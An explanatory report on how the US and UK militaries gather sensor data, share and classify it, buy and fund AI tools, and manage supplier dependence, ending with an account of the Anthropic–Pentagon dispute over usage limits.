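In 2024 the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald deployed with Enterprise Remote Monitoring, a program of record that predicts equipment failures. According to TWZ's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence System*, the software evaluated about 10,000 sensor readings a second from the ship's hull, mechanical and electrical systems. It once flagged a worn part with a long delivery time, early enough for the crew to order a replacement and collect it at the pier. This account comes from Zac Staples, whose company built the software, and the Navy did not answer TWZ's questions before publication.

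### Recording and storing the readings

Software can use a reading only if somebody records it digitally. Staples says sailors on most American warships still write down pressures and temperatures from gauges on clipboards. The Fitzgerald's crew received smartphone-like devices to enter the readings instead.

The ship then has to store the data. Lieutenant Artem Sherbinin, chief technology officer of the Navy's AI task force for surface ships, said in 2024 that each warship produced about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. Inside Defense (2024) reported that the Navy was capturing "miniscule percentages" of this because ships had too little storage and the Pentagon was reluctant to pay for more. Another destroyer, the USS Mason, sent home about five terabytes of data on its Red Sea operations (USNI News, *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders*,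 2024), which is as much as a warship produces in 48 minutes at Sherbinin's rate.

If each engine reading takes up 16 bytes (an assumption), 10,000 readings a second come to about 14 gigabytes a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 150-terabyte total, so a ship can easily keep them all. For radar and other bulky data, a low capture rate can be acceptable, since a model learns very little from hours of empty sea. But somebody has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what a later model will need.

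The Navy has become faster at getting data off its ships. Sherbinin said this took weeks or months in late 2023, and that by mid-2024 the Navy was aiming for 24 hours. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (March 2026) reported delivery of the first kit that continuously records sensor data and prepares it on board for AI training. The supplier calls the programme "relatively nascent", and a single kit will not have changed the fleet's capture rate much.

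### Finding the data and getting permission

Once the readings exist, an analyst needs the right to use them. The manufacturer may own them under the support contract, as in the gearbox example. If the ministry owns them, the analyst still has to deal with classification.

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure could cause. Britain's three levels are official, secret and top secret. The United States uses confidential, secret and top secret, with unclassified material below them. Secret data sit on separate networks, open only to people who have a security clearance and need the data for their work. The temperature of one pump on a warship may be unclassified, but combined with the ship's position and speed it may show how hard the ship can run its engines, so the combined record may be secret. Moving data to a more secret network is fairly easy, but moving anything to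 a less secret one requires a check that no secrets go with it. This applies to trained models too, because a model can retain details of its training data.

The analyst also has to know that the data exist. While leading the Navy's task force, Captain Pete Kim told DefenseScoop that the surface fleet had "no common data ecosystem, no data catalog, and not enough clean data". In 2024, Colonel Chris Anderson called the Army's data "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’*.

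Both countries have chosen a federated remedy, which leaves data with the offices that produce them. Each office publishes a catalogue entry describing what it holds, how secret it is and how to request it. An analyst can then search for "destroyer engine temperatures" instead of telephoning around the fleet. In the data mesh that British leaders promised in June 2026, each dataset also has an owner responsible for its quality, and the UK Ministry of Defence wants central services to support the network of owners. This arrangement avoids copying everything into one store, but it depends on hundreds of offices keeping their entries up to date, mostly for other people's benefit.

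Hegseth's seven-day limit for justifying a refusal to share data changes the incentives for reluctant offices. Officials used to gain nothing by releasing data and risk blame if it leaked, and they could refuse without consequences. Now officials who refuse must explain why to an Under Secretary, who can take the matter to the Deputy Secretary.

However, the order leaves gaps. The Department of War set a deadline for justifying a denial but none for answering a request, so an office can keep delaying its answer without having to justify a denial. The rule also covers only requests from the CDAO, so an analyst in a brigade would first have to persuade the CDAO to make the request. The best measure of the rule's success would be the number of days between a request and usable data.

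### Labels and false records

A model that predicts failures learns from labelled examples, such as a recording of vibrations marked "bearing failed two days later". Well-maintained ships produce few of these, so Navy engineers in Philadelphia deliberately degraded an air compressor's performance, as Infanti (2026) describes in *NSWCPD Applies AI and Machine Learning to Predictive Machinery Health*. They simulated air leaks, restricted the inlet and interfered with the cooling water while sensors recorded the vibrations. Their models reduced thousands of vibration features to ten indicators that reliably flagged common faults. The engineers have yet to find out whether this works at sea, and each type of machine will need its own model.

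Repair records are the other main source of labels, and they can be very poor. *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) examined the US Army's records for 4,097 bulldozers and found that over 82 percent of the 196,516 observations were useless. Roughly 62 percent of the vehicles had obvious anomalies, such as odometers that ran backwards. In a typical month, more than half of all maintenance entries recorded 12 minutes of work or less, though many of the tasks should take hours. A few very large entries offset the tiny ones, so the totals looked reasonable to commanders.

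Callahan and colleagues, who are Army data specialists, attribute inaccurate records to incentives rather than laziness. Accurate entries take time and don't benefit the soldier who types them, while commanders check only that the entries exist. Ordering people to report more therefore increases compliance without improving accuracy. An office could likewise deliver the American data catalogues on time but fill them with errors, such as odometer readings that decrease over time.

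Their remedy is to make the data useful to the people who enter them. An experimental Army platform for tracking aircraft mechanics' training replaced paper forms. It fills in repeated details, warns of deadlines and shows mechanics their own progress. Units across Army aviation have adopted it, and its developers have used the data to build a model of mechanics' skills. They give no error rates from before and after the change, so the improvement is plausible but unmeasured.

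Software can also make some untidy records usable. The Navy uses machine learning to sort sailors' notes on why maintenance was late. DVIDS's *The evolution of Surface Fleet maintenance management* describes one case in which delays that seemed unrelated turned out to come from a shortage of parts across many ships.

### Putting the model aboard

Developers of the Fitzgerald's software train its models in the cloud (large data centres that users reach over a network). The finished models could run there too, but then the ship would have to send its readings ashore. The table shows how long it would take to send one day's data over a slow link and a fast one. The link speeds and the first row are invented for illustration.

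| Data from one day | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten indicators an hour from each of 1,000 machines | 4 megabytes | 31 seconds | Under a second |
| All the engine-room readings | 14 gigabytes | 31 hours | 2 minutes |
| All raw sensor data | 150 terabytes | 38 years | 14 days |

On the slow link, a day's engine readings take more than a day to send, so the ship falls further behind each day. Processing the readings on board and sending only the indicators prevents this backlog. The Fitzgerald's system fits in about half a server rack. Submarines have even less bandwidth, so the Philadelphia engineers are testing a small computer that sits beside the machine and reports only the most important results.

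Before software can run on an American defence network, it needs an authority to operate. Its developers document the system and its protections, assessors test them, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The approval applies to a particular system in a particular setting, and a significant change can reopen it. This process works badly for AI software that is updated often. Staples's company updates its software four times a year, so if every update needed a three-month review, a ship would receive each version just as the next one was ready.

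Hegseth's January memorandum called for rapid "reciprocity", where an official on one network accepts tests that another network's assessors have already done. The official then needs to examine only the differences, such as a connection to a ship's weapons. This reduces repeated testing, but officials have a reason to resist it. They remain responsible for their own networks, and the earlier assessors may have assumed fewer users or a weaker enemy.

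Maintenance leaders on the Fitzgerald check every recommendation, and the developers use their feedback to improve the models. These checks are essential because false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 10 of a ship's 1,000 components will fail next month, and the software catches nine of them but raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the healthy ones. The crew gets nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones, and may soon stop reading them. GAO's *Military Readiness* cites an airline that claims more than 95 percent of its warnings are valid. To match that, the ship's software could raise a false alarm for only about one healthy component in 2,000.

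Crews also have to act on correct warnings. In 2022 GAO found limited progress twenty years after the department first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance. Some aircraft had carried suitable sensors since 2002, but the services did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts. Only one Navy ship, the Mason, had tested how its crew responded to the warnings. The Fitzgerald's deployment suggests that the Navy has made progress since then, and Staples expected to add a dozen or more ships a year from 2026.

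### When the link fails

Unlike a ship's engineers, who can wait a day for an answer from shore, a platoon under fire needs answers quickly. A typical cloud application contacts a distant server to check who the user is, fetch the latest map and save any changes. If the enemy jams the radio or a hill blocks the signal, all three can fail. Soldiers may also switch off their radios because transmitting reveals where they are. Pearson and colleagues warned in 2018 that commercial products are designed for better communications than forces in combat can expect.

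The US Army had a mild form of this problem in 2026 while testing Next Generation Command and Control, its new system for sharing data between soldiers and commanders. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connectivity. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version had required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders made the suppliers replace this with a single login and further background security checks. The units were firing blanks, and the difficulties would probably be greater against a real enemy. The Army has requested $4 billion for the system in the 2027 financial year.

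One remedy is to keep a full copy of the data on each device and merge the copies later. Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes* lists a method for this, "conflict-free replicated data types", among three technologies already spreading through American units. Each tablet records its changes in a form that gives the same result regardless of the order in which other tablets receive them. If one isolated platoon marks three enemy vehicles and another marks two, both maps show five once the platoons reconnect. The method guarantees that the maps match, but they can still be wrong. For example, a vehicle that both platoons saw may appear twice.

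### Separate systems and open interfaces

Many military systems cannot exchange data even over a perfect network connection. Britain has traditionally bought its ships, aircraft and vehicles as complete packages from different suppliers. Pearson and colleagues explain that each package tends to come with its own information system, technical design and support arrangements, which makes it hard to reuse data or software elsewhere. Connecting ten such systems directly to one another takes 45 links, but if all ten follow a common standard, each needs only one connection.

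An open interface is a published description of how other software can exchange data with a system. Hegseth ordered programme managers to obtain interfaces that outside companies can use without help from the main contractor. The Army has since brought engineers from competing companies together to connect their products on its network, with lawyers, cyber teams and soldiers who write code on hand to remove obstacles. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* says that future contracts will require documented interfaces. Some results have already reached troops abroad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas*. This is quick progress, but keeping products connected through years of updates is harder than connecting existing ones at an event.

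Britain plans to spend £5.5 billion on a "Digital Backbone" of shared networks, data centres and cloud services. In UK Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), a minister says it will replace fragmented networks and services. The British Army's last large attempt at something similar went badly.

### Morpheus

Morpheus was meant to replace Bowman, the army's ageing system of radios and battlefield software. Bowman is a closed system, so the army depends on one supplier for changes. The MOD wanted an open design that would let any company supply new or replacement radios and applications, and it gave General Dynamics a £395 million contract to manage the transition.

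The company failed to deliver a laboratory-tested design in December 2020, and three years of negotiation followed before the contract ended in December 2023. *Upgrading the British Army's Tactical Communications*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, faults the MOD for asking for too much in too much detail, while allegedly leaving out electronic and cyber warfare. It also faults the company for not producing a workable design.

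By then the MOD had spent about £766 million on Morpheus, according to a minister's letter of August 2026 reported by the UK Defence Journal (2026). The journal's earlier article *Delays continue in Morpheus tactical comms programme* gave £828 million, perhaps because that figure covered a different period. The minister declined to break the total down. Morpheus was supposed to begin operating in 2025, and Bowman to retire in 2026. Forces News reported that the MOD has postponed Bowman's retirement to between 2031 and 2035.

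Morpheus remains paused, and the army is pursuing the project's aims in smaller steps. Reviewers rated the wider communications programme red in February 2025 and amber after a review that July. When an MP asked that autumn when Morpheus would be completed, the minister gave no date, according to a copy of the official answer on the website Parallel Parliament, *LE TacCIS Programme* (2025). The army has received 1,360 modern radios and extended Bowman's range with satellite and mobile-phone links. It is also buying a data system for soldiers on foot, with an initial contract worth £46 million and full roll-out due in 2027, according to the UK government's *Soldiers to get new AI capable radios, headsets and tablets*.

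Small steps are probably better, because soldiers get something useful even if a later step fails. But until Bowman is replaced, every new product has to work with it, which costs money and limits what the product can do. The MOD also plans to pay £150 million for 18 months of support for its existing tactical communications, according to UK Defence Journal's *Army radio support deal to go to Babcock* (2026). Anyone designing an AI tool for British soldiers today should assume it will have to run over Bowman into the 2030s.

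### The case for restricting data

Officials who refuse to share data often have good reasons. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies put far more material on a shared secret network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst, copied more than 250,000 diplomatic cables from it. When thousands of people have access to pooled data, one dishonest or careless user, or a hacker who steals one password, can do serious damage.

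Merging data can also make it more sensitive. A list of staff and a list of travel claims may each be fairly harmless, but together they could show a foreign intelligence service who works on a secret project. The British plan to integrate personnel and financial records also covers Office 365, which holds staff's emails and documents. People who gave the ministry their details to get paid did not necessarily agree to other uses. Pearson and colleagues raise these legal and privacy concerns, and add that fitting more sensors to military equipment can give an enemy signals to detect and openings for cyber attacks.

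Supporters of sharing reply that data also leak when they are not merged into one store. In 2022 a British defence official accidentally emailed out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. People send spreadsheets around partly because they have no better way to share data, and a proper system can check each request, limit what the user sees and keep a log. In a federated system, a thief who breaks into one office's data also does not automatically get everyone else's. Still, the thief could use the catalogue to find where to look next, and a log may reveal a theft only after it has happened.

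Officials can resolve much of the disagreement by considering what a particular user needs. An engineer predicting pump failures needs temperatures, running hours and repair dates, but usually not the ship's name and position. Removing those makes the data much safer to release. Personnel files and intelligence reports are harder to make safe this way because the sensitive details are often the useful ones. A ministry could therefore release machine data by default and require a specific case for releasing data about people and intelligence sources. The American order instead applies the same seven-day rule to both kinds of data, subject to the security guidelines.

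## Procurement and budgets

Once the data and networks are ready, a ministry still has to buy an AI tool and keep paying for it. Most of the rules for this have sensible purposes, but they developed around buying ships, aircraft and tanks and fit AI badly.

### From requirement to upkeep

Suppose an American army unit wants software that recognises enemy vehicles in drone video. The example is invented, but the rules are real.

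Officials often specify software as precisely as they would a ship, where moving the engine room is very expensive once the hull is built. For example, they might require software to recognise 30 types of vehicle with 90 percent accuracy. If the enemy has welded metal cages onto its vehicles by the time the software arrives two years later, the software could miss most of them. The supplier would still have kept to the contract, so the army would have to negotiate and pay for a change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) calls this approach, in which officials fix the requirements at the start and measure progress against them, linear development. The successful companies that GAO has studied let requirements change as they learn what the product can do and what its users need.

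OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, was mostly software. The Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion, GAO reported that June. Auditors had warned in 2019 that the programme was not acting on users' feedback and that its list of unresolved problems was growing.

Congress grants money for defence projects such as the recognition software in separate categories. Development money is normally available for two years, procurement money for three, and operation and maintenance money for one. This lets Congress see whether it is paying to design, buy or run something. These activities are easy to tell apart for a ship, but harder for software. An engineer working on the recognition software may spend the morning restoring accuracy lost when snow fell, which looks like maintenance, and the afternoon adding a new type of vehicle, which looks like development.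 Paying for one with money meant for the other can break the law. Officials on Project Linchpin, the US Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that five years of development followed by maintenance does not reflect the realities of AI. Congress began letting a few software programmes pay for all of this work from a single budget line in the 2021 budget.

The US budget calendar can delay funding for software long after a successful trial. If a unit's software trial succeeds in March 2027, the president's request for the 2028 financial year should already be with Congress. The software would have to wait for the 2029 request, so the money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, 19 months after the trial. A small supplier employing ten engineers at $200,000 each a year would spend about $3.2 million keeping the team together until then. If Congress passes the budget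 late, a stopgap law usually continues last year's spending and forbids new projects, which lengthens the wait.

Someone also has to request funding for the tool. The unit that ran the trial has no budget line in the five-year plan. The office that manages the army's drones has one, but to fund the tool it would have to cut something it has already promised to buy. In Britain, different officials hold the investment and operating budgets, so one can agree to buy a tool before anyone has agreed to pay for running it.

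Speeding up the contract alone would not help this unit much, because the money would still arrive in October 2028 even if the lawyers signed it in a day.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

For an April 2026 study of how American agencies buy AI, GAO auditors examined 13 acquisitions at four agencies: the DoD, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. Officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce recognised the same six problem areas.

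| Problem area | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Veterans Affairs staff lacked the technical knowledge to set good criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Data and intellectual property | Disaster officials could not share an AI tool's results with other agencies, because they had not secured the rights |
| Slow timetables and unsuitable contracts | An ordinary contract at Veterans Affairs can take two years to award |
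| Requirements and contract terms | Veterans Affairs' standard security wording did not protect veterans' information well enough |
| Testing | No well-defined test works for every kind of AI |
| Price and total cost | A proposal to the Army priced AI licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year |

The auditors chose the 13 cases for variety, so the study cannot show how common each problem is. It also relies on officials' accounts of their own projects, and they may find it easier to blame the rules than their own decisions. Still, people who process veterans' claims and people who buy targeting software described much the same problems, which suggests that many of these problems come from buying AI through government contracts rather than from anything specific to weapons.

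The vehicle in the table is the XM30, the Army's planned infantry fighting vehicle, which is meant to use computer vision to help its small crew find targets. Licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. Those figures imply a fleet of roughly 1,700. The licence for one vehicle would have cost $6 million over 20 years of service. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for cheaper terms.

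If the Army pays per vehicle, the bill grows with the fleet, although retraining a model for 1,700 vehicles is not 1,700 times as much work as retraining it for one. The Army could instead pay a fixed fee for updates to the whole fleet, or pay according to use. GSA chose payment by use for its government-wide chatbot service because it expected most employees to use it only a little. Payment by use might suit the XM30 in peacetime, but the bill would rise sharply in a war. A yearly licence is also a running cost, so it would compete for money with fuel, spare parts and training.

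The Army refused this offer, so it is weak evidence of what such software normally costs. Linchpin officials described a more general mistake, in which buyers count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to run it afterwards. Ships are also expensive to run, but navies can estimate the cost from decades of records.

Other buyers' experience would help, but the agencies were not recording it. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing ones enough to justify its price. Officials recorded no lessons, even though the department had several similar projects. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendation that they require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a repository that GSA runs.

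The repository would cost little and is worth setting up, because officials at every agency said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. But it could run into the same problem as the Army's maintenance records, because the official who writes up a failed purchase does the work and takes the embarrassment, while someone in another department benefits. A short form that officials must complete before they can close or renew a contract would probably produce more entries than a general duty to share.

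### Britain's three-month lane

The MOD has tried to speed up its contracts by sorting purchases into segments. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed signing contracts for large platforms within two years, for upgrades within one year and for commercial products within three months. The new model went live in April 2026, and its fastest segment has the three-month target. By comparison, CSIS reports an average of six and a half years for earlier contracts above £20 million.

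Comparing those two figures exaggerates the reform's effect. The old average includes complex military equipment as well as software, and a simple software contract probably took less time even under the old rules. A fair test would compare similar software contracts from before and after April 2026, counting from when a unit first asks for help. Otherwise the ministry could debate a purchase for a year before putting it in the lane and still meet the target. It is also too early to judge the products. If a contract entered the lane in April and took the full three months, its users would have had the tool for at most five months by early December.

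The lane affects how fast the ministry signs a contract more than what happens afterwards. CSIS notes that software and AI still go through CADMID and have no separate pathway. An earlier reform, the Integrated Procurement Model of 2024, added a "spiral" route, in which the ministry buys a basic version and improves it in rounds. This suits AI well, but CSIS finds that the ministry has not yet turned it into concrete contract terms.

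Two other changes address obstacles that signing contracts faster does not remove. The army's ASGARD programme can draw on a £900 million framework that already has 26 suppliers under contract, so it does not have to start procurement from scratch each time it wants a decision-support tool. The ministry has also ring-fenced £1.6 billion until 2030 for UK Defence Innovation, a new body that is meant to move inventions to the front line quickly. Setting money aside before the products are known directly addresses the 19-month wait in the American example, but it will help only if the new body can keep paying for a tool until a permanent owner takes over.

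### New managers and looser agreements in America

The Pentagon has changed who decides what the forces need. In 2025, Hegseth abolished the joint requirements process and told each service to review its own process within 90 days and find ways to speed it up. Central officials are now meant to focus on large problems instead of individual systems.

The department has also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related programmes. Steckler says the old arrangement split responsibility for a single attack drone between two offices. Congress wrote the new posts into law in the defence act for 2026 and gave their holders authority to change or stop projects. In principle, an executive whose radar project fails in February could spend the money on the vehicle-recognition software in March, without the 19-month wait.

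The executives cannot yet move money so freely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* explains that the department would first have to merge its many programme budget lines into broader portfolios, and that Congress would have to let the executives shift funds within them. Lawmakers like the new posts but hesitate to change the budget structure, because they doubt that the department uses its existing powers well. They have reason to be careful, because separate lines are one of the main ways Congress controls what the military buys, and an executive who can move money in a month can spend it on purposes Congress did not vote for.

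For AI, the department also uses "other transaction agreements", which generally fall outside the federal procurement rules. They can cover research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, later production. They appeal to companies that do not normally work for the government, partly because these companies can avoid special government accounting systems and have more room to negotiate over intellectual property. In July 2025 the DoD signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million, though actual spending may be lower. A successful prototype can sometimes move into production without a new contract, but the department still has to secure funding for that production.

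The early evidence on these reforms is mixed. In June 2026 GAO considered it too soon to see tangible results. Its 3 December assessment of the services' plans found that they include some good practices, such as giving the people affected a say in decisions, but do not fully adopt iterative development or give portfolio managers enough power to make trade-offs. Some people in the services were reluctant to hand over that power. The services also found it hard to coordinate requirements, budgets and acquisition, which have long been separate processes.

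### Sixty years of reform

Officials have promised faster buying many times before. Steckler cites an Army history of acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009, subtitled "An Elusive Goal". It found that study after study had reached the same conclusions and recommended similar changes, but that only minor improvements had followed.

The recent "middle tier of acquisition" is the closest American precedent for a fast lane. It lets programmes skip much of the normal process if they can produce a prototype or field a system within five years. Robertson (2024), in *Pentagon's contracting speed lane sometimes no faster, says watchdog*, reported that it was running into some of the same problems as ordinary procurement. Two years later, GAO identified one cause in its annual assessment. Of the 40 programmes that entered the lane between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, which then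 took longer to develop than the lane allowed.

The Army used this route for an augmented-reality headset. It has made three attempts since 2018, and nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs. The F-15EX fighter, whose main technologies were ready at the start, reached full production within five years. The Army also used this route for the XM30 vehicle, but did not identify its critical technologies until seven years into the effort, and then judged several of them immature.

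Fast-track procurement can cut the time officials spend on paperwork, but engineers still need as long to solve a hard problem. Britain's fast track should therefore work better for a tool that summarises maintenance reports than for a drone swarm that has to survive jamming. GAO recommended that programmes use such fast tracks only with mature technologies, or develop the immature ones separately, and the DoD agreed.

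Few programmes may use a procurement pathway even when it suits them. In March 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to prefer a dedicated software pathway with lighter requirements and regular releases. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found that three of the programmes it reviewed were using the pathway, up from none the year before. Another 48 were using modern software methods on other pathways, where the requirements process generally does not support those methods.

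GAO first blames incentives for this record. Officials have to secure money years ahead, then sign large contracts quickly so that no other programme can take the money. They get credit for spending the budget, whether or not the troops receive anything useful. The companies GAO admires reconsider each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have a working design. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, blames similar incentives, which favour continuity over experiment and make officials averse to risk.

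GAO's comparison warrants some caution. GAO chose the companies for their success, so it cannot tell how many failed firms worked the same way, and none of the 14 companies has to ask a legislature for money. But the finding that officials commit money too early does not depend on the comparison, and it is especially relevant to AI, where a better product may appear before the one already ordered arrives.

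The mid-2026 figures on weapons programmes reflect the system as it was before the new reforms, so they cannot show whether those reforms are working. Programmes that had delivered their first usable capability took about 11 years on average, while those that had not yet done so expected to take more than 12. In three reports between 2022 and 2024, GAO made recommendations on developing products iteratively, nearly all of which had still not been implemented in June 2026. A future defence secretary cannot abolish the new posts without Congress, which is an advantage over many earlier reforms.

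### Faster decisions with fewer people

Some of the steps that slow a purchase also protect the buyer. FEMA, the US disaster agency, wanted software to help communities prepare for floods and other hazards. It could not have met its deadlines with a new contract, so officials ordered through an existing one. This limited the terms they could set, and they could not require the supplier to test the software after the award. Agreements made outside the normal procurement rules carry a similar risk. GAO has found that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

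Abolishing the joint requirements process may also have drawbacks. Steckler calls it a slow but clarifying way to define what the military needs, and fears that without minimum standards companies will not know what to build and officials will not know what to buy. But GAO found in December that weaknesses in how the department set requirements and managed its portfolios contributed to billions of dollars of spending on equipment that did not consistently meet the forces' needs. These findings suggest the process was less clarifying than Steckler describes. The department probably loses little by dropping it, but still needs requirements of some kind. Officials on Maven learned this when vague early contracts left them unable to hold suppliers to account.

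A short requirement can still be strict. Instead of listing 30 vehicles, the army could ask for software that finds nine out of ten enemy vehicles in recent videos the supplier has never seen. If the army replaced the videos every three months, the metal cages would appear in the next set, and the supplier would have to deal with them to get paid. White House guidance to civilian and military agencies also encourages buyers to specify results and to test on data that the supplier cannot access. But somebody in government has to collect the videos, label them and judge the results.

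The Pentagon has fewer people to do such work than it had two years ago. It lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, according to Steckler. He also warns that the new portfolio offices combine specialised jobs, such as contracting and cybersecurity, that several teams used to share. In GAO's annual assessment, 40 of 48 weapons programmes reported staffing problems. One office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left, so its core staff shrank by about a quarter.

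Staff cuts may already have affected the troops. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that the cuts had allowed weapons to enter service with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive. Commanders can't plan around a weakness, such as software that fails in fog, if nobody has recorded it.

Hiring will not close the gap quickly. One programme office told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to recruit someone from outside government, get them security clearances and teach them enough to be useful. Until the gap closes, the department would do better to send fewer AI purchases through its fast routes and examine each one properly than to sign as many contracts as the new rules allow.

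## Suppliers, data rights and dependence on outside companies

A ministry can lose an AI tool even if it signed a good contract and funded the tool properly. The supplier may go bankrupt, triple the price or refuse to let the forces use the tool for a particular purpose. The ministry's options then depend on what it can run, change and hand to another company without the supplier's help.

### What it takes to keep a model working

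Suppose the company that made an army's vehicle-recognition software closes down. The software goes on working, but the enemy changes its camouflage and somebody has to retrain the model. A new company would need six things:

| Item | What it is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The labelled drone videos the model learned from | The new company has to collect and label videos again |
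| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers | The new company has to train a model from nothing |
| Test sets | Videos kept out of training, with the correct answers | Nobody can tell whether a new version is better |
| Configuration | Settings, such as how sure the software must be before it reports a vehicle | The same weights behave differently |
| Interfaces | Descriptions of how the software exchanges data with the drone and the map | The new version may not connect |
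| Right to modify | Legal permission to change the model and let another company do so | The army has the files but may not change them |

A licence to use the model, modify it and pass it to another contractor for defence work would be enough for the army, and would probably cost less than owning all of this. Test sets are the easiest item to obtain, because the army can make them from its own videos.

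The MOD's standard contract conditions cover software and technical documents but, according to CSIS, not training data, model weights, test sets or configuration. JSP 936 directs staff to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts, but it does not bind suppliers.

CSIS wants the MOD's commercial staff to write standard clauses once and reuse them. Some would set out the ministry's rights over each kind of asset. Contracts above a threshold, which CSIS leaves open, would also include:

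- **escrow**, in which a neutral third party holds the training data, weights and configuration, and releases them if the supplier fails or refuses access;
- **step-in rights**, which let the ministry take over the running of the service;
- **a named successor**, so that another company is ready to take the work on;
- **exit terms and minimum notice** before the supplier withdraws the service or changes it materially;
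- **migration tools**, including the documents needed to run the model somewhere else;
- **disclosure** of the outside models and components in the product, and of the countries where the computing takes place.

These clauses would protect the MOD better with small specialised models than with frontier models. A vehicle detector's weights may fit on a laptop, and a competent engineer could run them. A frontier model's weights are its developer's most valuable asset, so few developers would deposit them for one defence contract. Escrow copies also go out of date. If the supplier retrains its model every month, the MOD needs a new copy each time, and its engineers should check occasionally that they can start the model from it.

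The Pentagon puts more emphasis on making parts replaceable, which is one purpose of the open interfaces Hegseth ordered in January. Starting with the 2028 budget, each portfolio executive must also set aside money for software upgrades and for swapping components, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide to the January orders by the law firm Holland & Knight. Without money for a replacement, the Pentagon would get little use from the right to replace a supplier.

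### Why small firms struggle to sell to defence

Defence work suits companies that can afford to wait. A firm needs a security clearance before it can handle secret data, and even Anthropic, the well-funded American developer of the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting to get one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A start-up has to pay its engineers during the vetting, as it does while it waits for a budget.

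Data rights clauses that protect the MOD could drive away some of the suppliers it most wants. A small firm may have only one valuable model and could lose its business if the ministry passed that model to a competitor, whereas a large contractor can hand over one design and rely on its other contracts. CSIS recommends a review of where existing terms put small firms at a disadvantage. Escrow is a reasonable compromise, because the ministry gets the model only if the firm fails or breaks its promises.

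Large contractors may also shield their AI from competition. Suppose one wins a contract to build an armoured vehicle and support it for 25 years. The vehicle needs vision software, which the contractor can write itself or buy from a subcontractor of its choice. A small firm with better software has no way to offer it directly to the MOD, which may never compare it with the software the contractor chose. CSIS raises this as a question about British procurement and does not measure how often it happens. Using a large contractor also has an advantage, because someone has to make the software work with the vehicle's gun, radio and power supply, and take responsibility if it fails.

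Britain has made it easier for small firms to become defence suppliers. The MOD has set up a Defence Office for Small Business Growth, along with a commercial route for small and medium-sized firms and a lighter version of its enterprise agreements. Half the suppliers named on the £900 million framework that ASGARD uses are British firms of that size. Outside defence, the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit offers British AI companies investment, computing and research money, and under a March 2026 directive departments are to prioritise British suppliers.

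A place on a framework lets a firm compete for orders but does not guarantee any. The share of the £900 million that small firms receive would be a better measure of access than the number of firms on the list.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, mostly through other companies' products, including Maven. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention.

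In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial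 activity with the company, and in March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Vincent's October 2026 article on the court case, the government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, also raised practical concerns. He said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government argued in court that Anthropic might "pull the plug"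 at any time, even as it looked for ways to use the company's newest model against cyber threats.

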